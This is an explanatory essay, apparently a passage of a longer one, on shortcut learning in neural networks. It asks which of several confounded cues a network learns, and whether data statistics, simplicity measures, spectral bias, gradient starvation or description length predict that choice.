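# Which Cue a Neural Network Learns, and Whether Its Training Data Predict the Choice

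## The problem of several cues that fit the same data

A neural network classifier learns from labelled examples when an algorithm adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside the network, until its outputs match the labels. A cue is any property of the input that a model could use to predict the label, and the examples often contain more than one that would give the right answer. When two cues agree on every training example, the network may learn to rely on either of them or a mixture. Its score on similar data will look the same in each case, and the difference will show only on inputs where the cues disagree.

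Suppose an engineer wants a classifier that tells computer code from prose. She collects passages of each, but all her code has Spanish comments and variable names, and all her prose is in English. A network can get every training example right by recognising either code or Spanish. Code is the intended cue, the one she wants the model to use. Language is a shortcut cue, which predicts the answer in training but may not afterwards. Her training set is confounded because the two cues always point to the same answer. When researchers trained a language model on passages like these, it used the language cue.

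Two cues with two values each make a grid of four cells, and the engineer's data fill only two of them.

| | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|
| Code | in training, label 1 | not in training; the code rule gives 1, the language rule gives 0 |
| Prose | not in training; the code rule gives 0, the language rule gives 1 | in training, label 0 |

Training lowers the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels, averaged over the training examples. Every example is either Spanish code or English prose, and the two rules give identical outputs on both, so they have the same loss. Adding more examples of these two kinds would not distinguish the rules, and neither would the usual test on held-out data, because a random split draws the test set from the same two kinds.

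Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, proved the point for images of coloured shapes ("DNN" stands for deep neural network). Let Θ_colour be the set of parameter settings that classify by colour without error over the whole grid, Θ_shape the corresponding set for shape, and Θ_diag the set that classify the diagonal cells without error. A network that makes no errors over the whole grid makes none on the diagonal, so Θ_colour and Θ_shape both lie inside Θ_diag. They share no members, because no function can give both the colour answer and the shape answer in a cell where the two differ. Fitting the diagonal therefore leaves both kinds of solution open.

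A conflict test uses the cells that training left out, here Spanish prose and English code. On this small grid, the test can distinguish all four rules that fit the diagonal: "Spanish", "code", "Spanish or code" and "Spanish and code". A network that answers 1 in both conflict cells has learned the "or" rule, and one that answers 0 in both has learned the "and" rule. Scimeca and colleagues score such tests over the full grid once for each cue, using the labels that cue would assign. A network that always follows language would score 100% under the language labels and 50% under the code labels. If each cue has L values, the 50% becomes 1/L.

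The test can isolate only the cues that the tester has thought to list. If the engineer's Spanish code also has shorter lines than her English prose, a third rule, based on line length, fits the data, and a grid of language against code will not isolate it. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) notes that the field lacks a general and rigorous definition of a "feature", its word for a cue, and that experimenters have therefore worked with semi-synthetic images, whose cues are easier to specify.

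### Shortcut learning

Many failures of trained networks have this structure. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped them under the name "shortcut learning" in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. One network seemed to detect pneumonia in X-ray scans but did much worse on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to predict pneumonia from that hospital's rate of the disease.

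Geirhos and colleagues classify decision rules by which data they work on. Some rules fail even on the training data. Others fit the training data but fail on new examples from the same source, which is ordinary overfitting. A shortcut works on both and fails only when the data change in a way that leaves the intended rule accurate. To demonstrate this, they trained a fully connected three-layer network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. Shape, location and the number of white pixels all separated the two classes, since the moons were smaller. The network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the stars and moons moved to other corners.

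Nothing in the pictures marks shape as the right answer. The designer chose it, and using location is a "shortcut" only relative to that choice. The network has an inductive bias, a preference among rules that fit the training data equally well. Geirhos and colleagues argue that the architecture, the training data, the loss function and the optimiser (the procedure that updates the parameters) together determine how easily a network learns a given solution. The stars and moons example shows the role of architecture, because a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position of an image, could not have learned the location shortcut.

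### Statistics of the training data

Most real data sets are not perfectly confounded. Suppose the engineer's set has 1,000 passages: 450 of Spanish code with label 1, 450 of English prose with label 0, and 100 of Spanish prose, also with label 0. The predictivity of a cue is the share of training examples on which that cue alone gives the right label. Code gives the right label on all 1,000 passages, so its predictivity is 100%. Spanish gives the right label on 900, the 450 of Spanish code and the 450 of English prose, so its predictivity is 90%. The 100 passages of Spanish prose are counterexamples to the Spanish shortcut, and they make up 10% of the whole training set, which is the counterexample rate. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) use the same rate to measure the evidence against a shortcut.

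Percentages in this literature do not always have the same denominator. Lovering and colleagues cite a data set of sentence pairs in which the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other. Word overlap is a tempting shortcut, and 90% of the training examples with overlap are labeled "entailment". That percentage counts only the examples that contain the cue. The matching figure for Spanish in the engineer's set is 450 out of 550, or 82%, although the predictivity is 90%.

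Counterexamples rule out the pure language rule, but both the code rule and "Spanish and code" still fit every example, because the data contain no English code. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2021) tests how learners handle this kind of gap. In terms of the engineer's grid, it compares accuracy on English code after training on two different sets. One set contains only Spanish code and Spanish prose, and the other adds English prose. A learner that extracts the minimal rule should get English code right in both cases. A learner that goes by resemblance to stored examples should do worse when the training set includes English prose, because English code then shares one property with each class.

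Dasgupta and colleagues ran this experiment on points in a plane, with 300 points per class and 20 runs per model. A linear model showed no drop, while a Gaussian process, a method that predicts from similarity to the training points, showed a large drop. Neural networks showed a drop between these two, and it was greater for larger networks. The two cues were equivalent by design, so a difference in how easy they were to learn cannot explain the result.

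The same work shows why a single correlation between the cues does not describe a data set well enough. With English prose, Spanish prose and Spanish code in the proportions that Dasgupta and colleagues used, the correlation is 0.58 and the cell for English code is empty. By their formula, the correlation is also 0.58 if English makes up about 79% of the prose and 21% of the code, which leaves no cell empty. They found that data sets with equal correlations can lead to quite different behaviour on the missing cell. It is therefore safer to report the counts in all four cells.

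"Frequency" causes trouble of its own, because it has three meanings here. It can mean prevalence, which is how often a cue appears whatever the label: 55% for Spanish in the engineer's second set and 45% for code. It can mean agreement with the label, which predictivity measures. These two can differ widely. If a certain word occurs in 20 of 1,000 passages, all of them code, and half the passages are code, the word never misleads when it is present. Yet it gives the right label on only 520 passages, a predictivity of 52%. The remaining meaning belongs to a function and has nothing to do with counting examples. A mathematician can write a function as a sum of waves, and its Fourier frequency is high if the output swings back and forth quickly as the input changes. (Pictures have frequencies too, with coarse shading at the low end and fine detail at the high end.)

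### Measures of simplicity

The most common view is that a network learns the simplest of the cues that fit its data. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats shortcut bias and simplicity bias as the same thing, a built-in tendency of models to learn simpler cues rather than complex ones. More precisely, a simplicity bias is an inductive bias toward rules that are simple by some stated measure, and researchers have proposed several such measures.

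- Program length, or Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object, such as the list of labels that a cue assigns. No algorithm computes it in general, so in practice researchers estimate it.
- Description length is the number of bits needed to state a rule, plus the bits needed to correct its errors on the data. A crude rule is cheap to state and expensive to correct.
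- Fourier frequency counts a function as simple if slow waves make up most of it.
- Sensitivity is the number of single-position changes to an input that would flip the output, averaged over inputs. For images, researchers instead blend one picture into another in small steps and add up the changes in the output.
- Speed of learning ranks cues by how few examples or training steps a network needs to pick them up.

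Other measures of simplicity are geometric. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) count the straight pieces a classifier needs to separate the classes as well as possible using one cue alone. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* calls a network simple if its output depends on only a few directions in the input space.

These measures can give conflicting results for the same network. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) object that measures based on changes in the output depend on the output's size as well as the function's complexity. For a small change in input, the output of a steep straight line changes more than that of a shallow ripple, although the line is the simpler function. They instead compare a model's response to coarse image content with its response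 to fine detail, which cancels the overall size of the outputs but limits the measure to images.

If "simple" means "learned first", the claim that networks learn simple cues first is true by definition, and no experiment could count against it. Geirhos and colleagues write that deep networks "always learn the easiest possible solution to a problem", but that finding out which solutions are easy means separating the effects of architecture, data, loss and optimiser. Until someone does that, their claim rules out no result. Description length can have the same problem. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) estimate a rule's description length from the network's own learning curve, by adding up the extra loss on new examples before the network has converged. A rule then counts as simple if this network learns it quickly, and another learner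 would give a different figure.

There are two ways to avoid this problem. Shah and colleagues count straight pieces, which anyone can do without training a network. Marty and colleagues first measure each cue separately, on data in which they have shuffled all the other cues, and then test which cue a network follows when both are available. Although the measurement comes from a learning curve, the prediction based on it could be wrong, so it isn't true by definition.

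The cue that a network learns first need not be the one that determines its answers. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes ResNets, a common type of image network, that classified single objects by shape although they had learned colour earlier. Any account that equates how quickly a network learns a cue with how much it uses that cue has to explain cases like this.

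### What "predictable" can mean

The claim that the choice of cue is predictable can mean any of three things, depending on what the forecaster can see.

The strongest claim is that the training data alone predict which cue a network will learn. When two cues are perfectly confounded, the cell counts can't support such a prediction, because they stay the same if the names of the cues are swapped. The prediction has to use something else in the inputs, perhaps the program length of each cue or the number of pixels it covers. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) argue that predictivity alone does not explain which cue a network uses, even when the cues differ in reliability. In the stars and moons example, a fully connected network and a convolutional one can learn different rules from identical pictures, so no prediction based only on the pictures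 can be right about both. The data might still predict the choice for most architectures in use.

Predicting the choice of cue from the data plus a measurement of the network is less demanding than predicting it from the data alone. Hermann and colleagues call the quantity to be measured availability, meaning how easily a given network can pick up a cue from the input. Lovering and colleagues measure it in language models as extractability, the number of bits a classifier needs to learn to read the cue from a pretrained model. The measurement must be made independently of the competition between cues that it is meant to predict, or the prediction is circular. It may also apply to only one way of learning. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) points out that extractability does not carry over easily to models that learn a task from examples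 in the prompt, without any change to their parameters.

Results from earlier experiments can be used to predict which cue a network will learn, without a theory of simplicity. A researcher can train networks on many pairs of confounded cues, record which cue each network relies on and by how much, and fit a score to every cue, much as chess federations rate players. These scores are called feature strengths, and the difference between two of them predicts the result for a pair that hasn't been tested. The method gives no score to a cue that was in none of the experiments, and it doesn't explain why networks prefer some cues to others.

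Chance limits all three kinds of forecast because two runs on the same data can start from different random parameters and learn different rules. Dasgupta and colleagues define the bias toward a cue as average accuracy on the conflict test minus one half. This measure is zero if every run is undecided, but also if half the runs follow one cue and half follow the other. In the second case, even an exact forecast of the average would not help an engineer predict which cue a single network will follow.

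## Theories of why networks prefer simple functions

When two cues fit the training data equally well, any consistent preference for one must come from the network or its training procedure. Three mechanisms could produce such a preference. Most possible parameter settings may produce simple functions. Training may fit slowly varying functions sooner than quickly varying ones. And a cue that lowers the loss early may leave little error for the network to reduce by learning the others. All three mechanisms can operate in the same network, but they rest on different meanings of "simple" and do not always favour the same cue.

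### Volume in parameter space

An untrained network with randomly set parameters still computes some function of its inputs. Setting the parameters at random many times and counting how often each function f appears gives an estimate of its probability, P(f). A function with a high P(f) occupies a large volume of the parameter space, so training is more likely to find it.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, argue that these probabilities are extremely uneven. They start from a bound in algorithmic information theory, the mathematical study of program length:

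P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K(f) + b)

Here K(f) is an approximation to the program length of f, and the constants a and b depend on the architecture but not on f. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the highest probability a function can have. The bound requires that the map from parameters to functions is simple to describe and that many parameter settings give the same function, both of which are true of neural networks.

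The bound limits how probable a complex function can be, but it does not guarantee that a simple function is probable. A function drawn at random will usually have a probability close to its upper bound, but a particular simple function may still be rare. The bound also does not prove that networks have a bias. Valle Pérez and colleagues say that if there is a bias, it will take this form.

They therefore tested a small network with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden layers of 40 units and a single output of 0 or 1. The seven inputs can be combined in 128 ways, so there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38. Some functions came up repeatedly in a sample of ten billion random networks, which would almost certainly not happen if all functions were equally likely. Their probabilities fitted a formula in which the r-th most common function has probability 1/(r × ln 2^128). By that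 formula, the most common function appears about 1% of the time, more than 10^36 times its equal share.

To measure complexity, Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function's 128 outputs as a string and used a Lempel-Ziv measure, which gives a low score to strings with many repeated patterns. All the high-probability functions had low complexity. Probability also correlated with the size of the shortest Boolean expression for the function and with two measures related to sensitivity. These measures did not fully agree, and it is still unclear which of them best captures the regularities of real data.

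If a training procedure picks at random among the parameter settings that fit the training set S, then by Bayes' rule the probability that it ends with a function f is P(f)/P(S) if f fits every example and zero otherwise. P(S) is the same for every function that fits, so the odds between two such functions are P(f₁)/P(f₂), the same as before training. If both probabilities equal their upper bounds and a is 1, a function whose description is ten bits shorter is favoured by 1,024 to 1.

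A correlation between probability and simplicity does not show that the bias makes networks generalise. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* by changing the strength of the bias while keeping the architecture fixed. Their networks used tanh, an S-shaped activation function (the function that each unit applies to its summed input). In such networks, a wider spread of random starting weights weakens the bias. They compared spreads of 1 and 8, training each network on 64 of the 128 inputs and testing it on the rest, with 1,000 random starts for each target function. With a spread of 1, the most common learned function was typically simpler than the target. With a spread of 8, it was typically more complex, and errors on simple targets were much higher.

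The network with a spread of 8 was still strongly biased toward simple functions by one measure, since its simplest functions were about 10^25 times more probable than the average function. But the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. At a spread of 1, the probability of each function falls at about the same rate as K increases, so every level of complexity is about equally likely. At a spread of 8, the probability falls too slowly to offset the growing number of functions, so complex functions are more likely in total even though each one is less likely than a simple one.

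The same counting applies to a choice between cues. Many functions besides the pure colour rule follow colour on most conflict inputs, so the relevant odds are between two large families of functions. Program length gives a clear prediction when one cue needs a much longer rule, for example when the cues are a tint over the whole picture and whether the number of bright spots is odd. It gives no clear prediction when the cues are a tint and one bright pixel in the corner, because each rule compares a single quantity with a threshold. The number of training examples does not affect this comparison, unlike in the description-length account of Marty and colleagues.

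### Spectral bias

Spectral bias describes the order in which a network learns different parts of a function, while volume is about where training ends up. Rahaman and colleagues found in 2019 that networks fit the low-frequency parts of a target function before the high-frequency ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki and colleagues, 2020) cites several studies with the same finding.

The mechanism is easiest to see in a very wide network, whose parameters change so little in training that its output is almost a linear function of them. The neural tangent kernel then describes its learning. For each pair of inputs, this kernel gives the effect that a training step on one has on the output for the other. Its main directions are patterns of output across the training set. With squared error as the loss, the error along each pattern shrinks independently of the others:

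error(t) = error(0) × e^(−λt)

The rate λ differs from pattern to pattern and is generally larger for slow waves. Suppose one pattern has a rate of 1 and another a rate of 0.1. By time 3, the error along the first pattern has fallen to 5% of its initial value, and the error along the second to 74%. If training stopped then, the network would have fitted little of the second pattern.

When cues compete, spectral bias leads a network to learn first the cue whose rule changes more gradually across the input space. The rule can be more gradual when the cue's values are further apart. For example, if a tint takes the values −3 and 3 in the two classes and a corner pixel takes −1 and 1, the output can change a third as fast along the tint and still separate the classes. But with enough training the network also learns the slower patterns, so it may end up relying on a different cue from the one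 it learned first, as the ResNets that learned colour before shape did.

Slow variation of a function is also different from coarse detail in a picture, though some evidence links the two. Chang and colleagues smoothed the activation functions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and then trained it further on a classification task. In a 50-layer ResNet, sensitivity to fine detail fell from 2.06 to 1.33 as they increased the smoothing, while sensitivity to coarse content barely changed (3.28 to 3.22). In a 101-layer ResNet, sensitivity to fine detail fell overall, from 7.45 to 3.00, but rose at one intermediate setting.

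### Gradient starvation

Classification networks usually minimise cross-entropy instead of squared error, and under cross-entropy they no longer learn each pattern independently of the others. An example contributes a large gradient while the network gets it wrong and almost none once the network classifies it correctly and confidently. If one cue is enough to make the network confident, little gradient remains for learning the others. *Gradient Starvation* is named after this effect. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) had earlier introduced the term for a case in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones.

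A logistic regression with two cues is enough to show it. Let the label y be +1 or −1, the larger cue x₁ = 3y and the smaller cue x₂ = y. Both cues are perfectly predictive. The output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its sign is the predicted label. Multiplying the output by the label gives the margin m, which is 3w₁ + w₂ for every example, and the loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). Gradient descent with very small steps changes the weights at the rates

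dw₁/dt = 3g and dw₂/dt = g, where g = 1/(1 + e^m).

The factor g measures the remaining error. It starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the margin grows. Both weight updates are multiplied by g, so weights that start at zero grow in the ratio 3:1. Each cue contributes its weight times its value to the output. The larger cue has three times the weight and three times the value, so the contributions are in the ratio 9:1, and the network always follows the larger cue when the two conflict.

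The 9:1 ratio comes from the scales alone and would be the same under squared error. Starvation affects how far the smaller cue's weight grows. The table gives that weight at time 10, both when the smaller cue is alone and when it is paired with a second cue of scale 1 or 3.

| Companion cue | Weight of the smaller cue | Remaining error factor g |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2.18 | 0.10 |
| scale 1 | 1.45 | 0.05 |
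| scale 3 | 0.46 | 0.01 |

Next to a cue of scale 3, the smaller cue reaches about a fifth of the weight it would reach alone. Longer training does not close the gap. At time 1,000, the smaller cue's weight is 0.92 next to the larger cue and 6.90 alone, a ratio of less than one seventh.

Pezeshki and colleagues define starvation similarly. One feature starves another if increasing the strength of the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens in a very wide network with two classes and two features of unequal strength, if some examples carry both features. Their "features" are independent directions in the network's response to the data, not cues that a person would name. In the logistic regression above, the two cues rise and fall together in every example, so they would count as a single feature. The theorem covers the more common case in which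 examples carry the features in different proportions.

The effect can be abrupt. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a two-layer network to separate two classes of points in a plane that no straight line could divide, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both horizontal and vertical position. After they shifted the points slightly, opening a straight gap of 0.1 between the classes, the network used only the horizontal position. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard methods against overfitting did not restore the curved boundary.

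Their results on coloured digits need more careful interpretation, because colour was the more predictive cue in the training set and a network could be expected to rely on it even without starvation. The task was to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Because 25% of the labels were wrong, shape could predict at most 75% of them correctly. Colour agreed with the label in 90% of the images in one part of the training data and 80% in the other, but in only 10% of the test images. A network with ordinary training scored 23.7% on the test, while one given only greyscale digits scored 73.0%.

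Pezeshki and colleagues' proposed remedy, spectral decoupling, is better evidence for their mechanism. It replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs, which keeps the network from becoming so confident that the gradient disappears. With this change, test accuracy rose to 68.4%. The network still used colour, and on blank images that carried only a reversed colour it did as badly as the ordinary network, at 9.4%. But it was less confident in what colour indicated, so shape could outweigh colour when both were present. The researchers acknowledge that they tuned the penalty on the test data, so the 68.4% shows what it can do under favourable conditions.

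The penalty could not have changed the outcome in the two-cue regression, because it acts on the weights only through their common output, so they would still grow in the ratio 3:1. It needs at least a few examples in which the cues differ. A set of 162,000 celebrity photographs included 1,387 of blond men, and a network with ordinary training classified hair colour correctly for only 40% of them. A version of the penalty with four tuned settings raised that figure to 83%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%.

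Starvation predicts that the stronger of two cues will suppress the weaker. A cue's strength can come from its scale or from how many examples carry it, and a researcher can in principle compute that strength from the untrained network. The proof assumes that the network's features do not change during training, so it does not cover a cue that several layers must first learn to detect, which may be the case for an object's shape.

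### Variance in the input

The cues in the regression have variances of 9 and 1, the same ratio as their contributions to the output. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) attribute the early lead to variance. They show that, if the inputs are not too similar to one another, the leading directions of the neural tangent kernel lie close to the directions in which the raw inputs vary most. The network therefore learns a cue faster at first if that cue accounts for much of the variance in the inputs. Hermann and colleagues use a kernel in a related way to analyse availability.

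Li and colleagues tested this on another version of the coloured digits, in which 90% of the digits 0–4 were red and 90% of the digits 5–9 were green. Colour explained 25.43% of the pixel variance, and the digit group (0–4 or 5–9) explained 16.61%. As predicted, the network relied on colour early in training.

Colour accounts for almost all of the variance attributed to the digit groups. If the classes are of equal size, the average colours of the two digit groups differ by 0.8 times the difference between red and green, because each group is 90% one colour and 10% the other. Variance scales with the square of this difference, so colour alone would give the digit groups 0.64 × 25.43%, or about 16.3%. That leaves roughly a third of a percentage point for shape. The gap between the cues is therefore far wider than the gap between the published figures, which makes colour's early lead even less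 surprising.

Later in training, the digit group became the dominant cue. The labels in this data set contained no deliberate errors, so shape always predicted the label correctly, while colour did so only 90% of the time. In Pezeshki and colleagues' version, colour was the more reliable cue, and the trained network followed it. Variance may explain which cue leads at first in both cases, but predictivity is also needed to explain why the end results differ.

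The way a network trains also affects which cue it learns. Ordinary training computes each update from a small random batch of examples, and smaller batches make the updates noisier. Li and colleagues found that networks relied less on colour when trained with smaller batches, and more on colour when random noise was added to the images. They also examined the gradient that each image produced at the end of training. The gradients still separated the images by colour when each update had used the whole data set, but separated them by digit group when updates had used batches of 128.

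One explanation treats the training examples as players in a game, each strengthening either a part of the network that handles shape or a part that handles colour. Noise in the updates then lets the shape strategy take over. This explanation depends on the network having two such parts. In one check of a 32-unit layer, three units served shape and one served colour, which gives the assumption some support, but only from a single small network.

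According to the variance account, the network should learn the tint before the corner pixel, because the tint changes every pixel. Program length could not predict this order. The variance account does not cover cues that leave the average picture unchanged. For example, a texture whose light and dark patches fall in different places in each image may explain almost none of the variance between group averages, although a convolutional network can detect it easily.

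### Architecture or optimiser

According to the volume argument, the bias toward simple functions comes from the architecture, and gradient descent merely finds functions that many parameter settings produce, whereas the starvation argument attributes the bias to the combination of gradient descent and cross-entropy loss.

Valle Pérez and colleagues defend the architectural view by pointing out that networks also generalise with other optimisers, including some that use no gradients. In the studies they cite, training on small batches instead of the full data set changed accuracy by at most a few percentage points. Work on untrained networks also supports their view, since a bias that exists before training cannot come from the optimiser. Chang and colleagues describe one such study, in which Teney and colleagues (2024) found that the activation function and the weights that rescale values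 between layers could each raise or lower the simplicity bias. Chang and colleagues hold that the bias comes from the architecture and that gradient descent can reinforce it.

A follow-up, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), used an algorithm to design the activation function. The algorithm represented the function as about 50 points joined by straight lines, trained a fresh network with it, measured how well the network did on held-out examples, and adjusted the points' heights. For image classification, the result closely resembled smooth versions of the ReLU, the standard activation function, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. When the network instead had to output the class of the same images as a number on a scale, the algorithm produced jagged functions, which gave higher accuracy and more complex input-output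 behaviour than ReLUs.

The same happened with data in tables, where a small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can change the right answer completely. On 16 such data sets, ordinary ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, and learned activation functions closed the gap. In cases of shortcut learning, Teney and colleagues report that different activation functions could steer a network toward different image features. A network can therefore learn different cues from the same training data if its activation function changes.

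Such changes appear to reverse the bias by one measure but only weaken it by another. The tanh networks with a spread of 8 mostly produced complex functions, but any one of their simplest functions was still far more likely than an average function.

The two-cue regression can separate the contributions of architecture and optimiser. If the two weights are drawn at random from the same bell curve centred on zero, about 80% of the pairs that classify the training data correctly follow the larger cue on a conflict input. (The training input and the conflict input lie 36.9 degrees apart, and the share is 1 − 36.9/180.) Gradient descent from zero follows the larger cue every time. The architecture and the scale of the inputs therefore already favour that cue, and the optimiser raises its share from about 80% to 100%. The two rules have equal program length, so the complexity bound would have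 predicted no preference between them, although their volumes differ by four to one.

Larger networks may behave differently. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, a 2023 preprint by Mingard and colleagues, cites a comparison across many data sets and architectures in which random sampling and gradient descent found each function with roughly the same probability. But the preprint tries to explain why networks generalise at all, and it leaves aside the smaller differences that tuning can make. The choice between two cues that both fit the data could easily be one of those differences, and ordinary test accuracy would not reveal it.

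Chance also enters through the starting weights. In the regression, training never changes the quantity w₁ − 3w₂, because w₁ grows three times as fast as w₂. Suppose the weights start at −1 for the larger cue and 1 for the smaller. The network classifies every training example correctly once w₂ passes 1.2, but it keeps following the smaller cue in conflicts until w₂ reaches 1.5, when the loss is about 0.05. If training stopped as soon as accuracy reached 100%, the network would follow the smaller cue, which all these theories predict should lose.

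## Predicting the switch between cues from description length

A network may follow a shortcut after training on a thousand examples and the intended cue after training on a hundred thousand. The mechanisms above don't give the data set size at which this switch happens, but Marty and colleagues derive it by treating learning as data compression.

Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the inputs, and the sender must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. She can state a rule that predicts the labels and then send corrections. This is a two-part code. If the rule gives the right label a probability p, the correction takes −log₂ p bits: 1 bit when p is a half, 0.15 bits when p is 0.9 and 3.3 bits when p is 0.1. These are the same quantities as the cross-entropy loss, measured in bits. For N examples, the message has a length of

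C + N × e

where C is the number of bits needed to state the rule and e is the excess cost per example, meaning the average correction beyond what noise in the labels makes unavoidable. The unavoidable part is the same for every rule and drops out of any comparison.

The theory is that a trained network behaves as if it had picked the rule with the shortest message. Bayes' rule gives a reason to expect this: if each extra bit of rule length halves a function's probability before training, the most probable function after training is the one with the smallest total. A simple rule with cost C₁ and excess e₁ ties with a more complex and more accurate one when C₁ + N × e₁ = C₂ + N × e₂, which gives

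N = (C₂ − C₁) / (e₁ − e₂).

In a hypothetical case, a shortcut takes 50 bits to state and wastes 0.30 bits per example, while the intended rule takes 500 bits and wastes 0.05. The switch comes at 450/0.25 = 1,800 examples, where both messages are 590 bits long. If the shortcut is more reliable and wastes only 0.15 bits per example, the switch moves to 450/0.10 = 4,500 examples.

When the two labels are equally common and a cue is right on a share q of the examples, encoding the labels with the best use of the cue takes −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) bits per example. That is 0.81 bits at 75%, 0.47 at 90% and 0.08 at 99%. If the intended cue is always right, the switch away from a shortcut therefore takes about ten times as much data when the shortcut is right 99% of the time as when it is right 75% of the time. At 100% the cues are perfectly confounded and switching saves no bits, so the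 theory predicts that the network learns the rule with the shorter description, however large the data set.

### Measuring the cost of a rule

Nobody can read C directly from a network's weights. Marty and colleagues estimate it by prequential coding, which Blier and Ollivier (2018) applied to deep networks in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*. The sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first batch of labels using the network's predictions, the receiver decodes them, and both train their copies on that batch in exactly the same way. They then use the improved network for the next batch. By the end, the receiver has all the labels and the trained network, without being sent any weights. Blier and Ollivier compressed the labels of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, to 4,100 bits, about 2% of their original length, with a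 network that classified 99.5% of the test images correctly.

A learning curve plots the loss on each new batch against the number of examples already seen, and the area under it is the length of the whole message. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) explains that a horizontal line at the height of the final loss splits this area in two. The part below the line is the length needed to encode the labels given the final network, and the part above it is the length needed to encode the network itself. An invented learning curve for a digit cue illustrates the arithmetic.

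| Examples already seen | Loss on the next labels (bits each) | Labels in the batch | Bits sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 100 | 60 |
| 200 | 0.3 | 200 | 60 |
| 400 | 0.1 | 400 | 40 |
| 800 | 0 | all later ones | 0 |

The final loss is zero, so all 260 bits count toward the rule. A cue that the network learned within 20 examples would take about 20 bits.

Marty and colleagues get a separate figure for each cue by shuffling the other cues in the data. They train new networks on increasing amounts of this data and measure the excess area. For e, they test the resulting network on images with the original mixture of cues.

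A network can also learn a cue partially. After 200 examples, the network in the table has a crude version of the digit rule with a loss of 0.3 bits, and the area under its learning curve above that level is only 100 bits. Marty and colleagues also count such crude versions as candidates. If a learning curve keeps falling, the version with the shortest message at N examples is the one a network would learn from N examples, and the length of that message equals the area under the curve up to N. This assumes that the network's loss is the same whether or not the other cues are shuffled. For the prediction, one can therefore train a separate network on each cue alone and add up its losses on new examples. A network that has both cues should follow the cue with the smaller sum.

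This differs from predicting that the network will use whichever cue works better at a given data set size. Suppose the digits in the table compete with a colour that is right 90% of the time and takes 20 examples to learn. From 200 examples onward, a network trained on digits alone would predict better than one trained on colour alone. But the digit network's running total would stay higher until about 460 examples, because its early predictions were poor. According to the theory, a network trained on both cues should keep relying on colour until then.

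Every bit of a prequential message encodes a label, so showing that the excess area measures the network's own description length requires an argument. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, give a proof for a closely related quantity, which subtracts the final network's loss on its training data. On average, this excess is an upper bound on the number of bits needed to specify the trained network, given the inputs and the training procedure. The proof applies to networks that fit their training labels closely but do not memorise them so strongly that the parameters nearly identify the labels. Of the 99 networks they trained on a set of photographs in 100 classes, three had a negative excess, which cannot be an upper bound on a length. All three classified less than a quarter of their training images correctly.

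The choice of which loss to subtract matters when labels are noisy. A network that memorises N random labels has a final training loss of zero, so the measure Yang and colleagues use would assign it about N bits, although it has learned no rule. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, instead subtract the loss on new examples, which gives a value near zero for random labels. Marty and colleagues also use the loss on unseen data, which suits an experiment with deliberately flipped labels.

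Donoway and colleagues include the training algorithm and the starting weights in their definition, because the same labels take fewer bits to send if the network already predicts them well. The activation function also affects which cue a network learns. In *Neural Redshift* (2024), each image paired a digit with a coloured band, and networks whose activation functions gave them a stronger simplicity bias relied on the colour rather than the digit. The description-length theory can account for this only if researchers measure the description lengths again for each kind of network. Pre-training should also change these lengths, and Marty and colleagues expect it to let networks learn complex rules from less data.

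### Digits, colours and watermarks

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on Colored-MNIST, another version of the coloured digits, with the same two classes (0–4 and 5–9) and images of 32 by 32 pixels. The network was fully connected, with two hidden layers of 256 units. Each image belonged to one of two environments. In the first, images with label 0 were green and images with label 1 were red. In the second, the colours were reversed. The images could also carry a watermark, a pattern of 32 on-or-off pixels in the rightmost column, drawn from a bank specific to the image's environment.

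Scenario A had no watermark. The labels had no errors, so the digit was always right, while colour was right only for the 75% of images that came from the first environment. Colour was easy to learn, but relying on it added 0.81 bits per example to the description length. The theory predicted that networks would follow colour in small data sets and the digit in larger ones.

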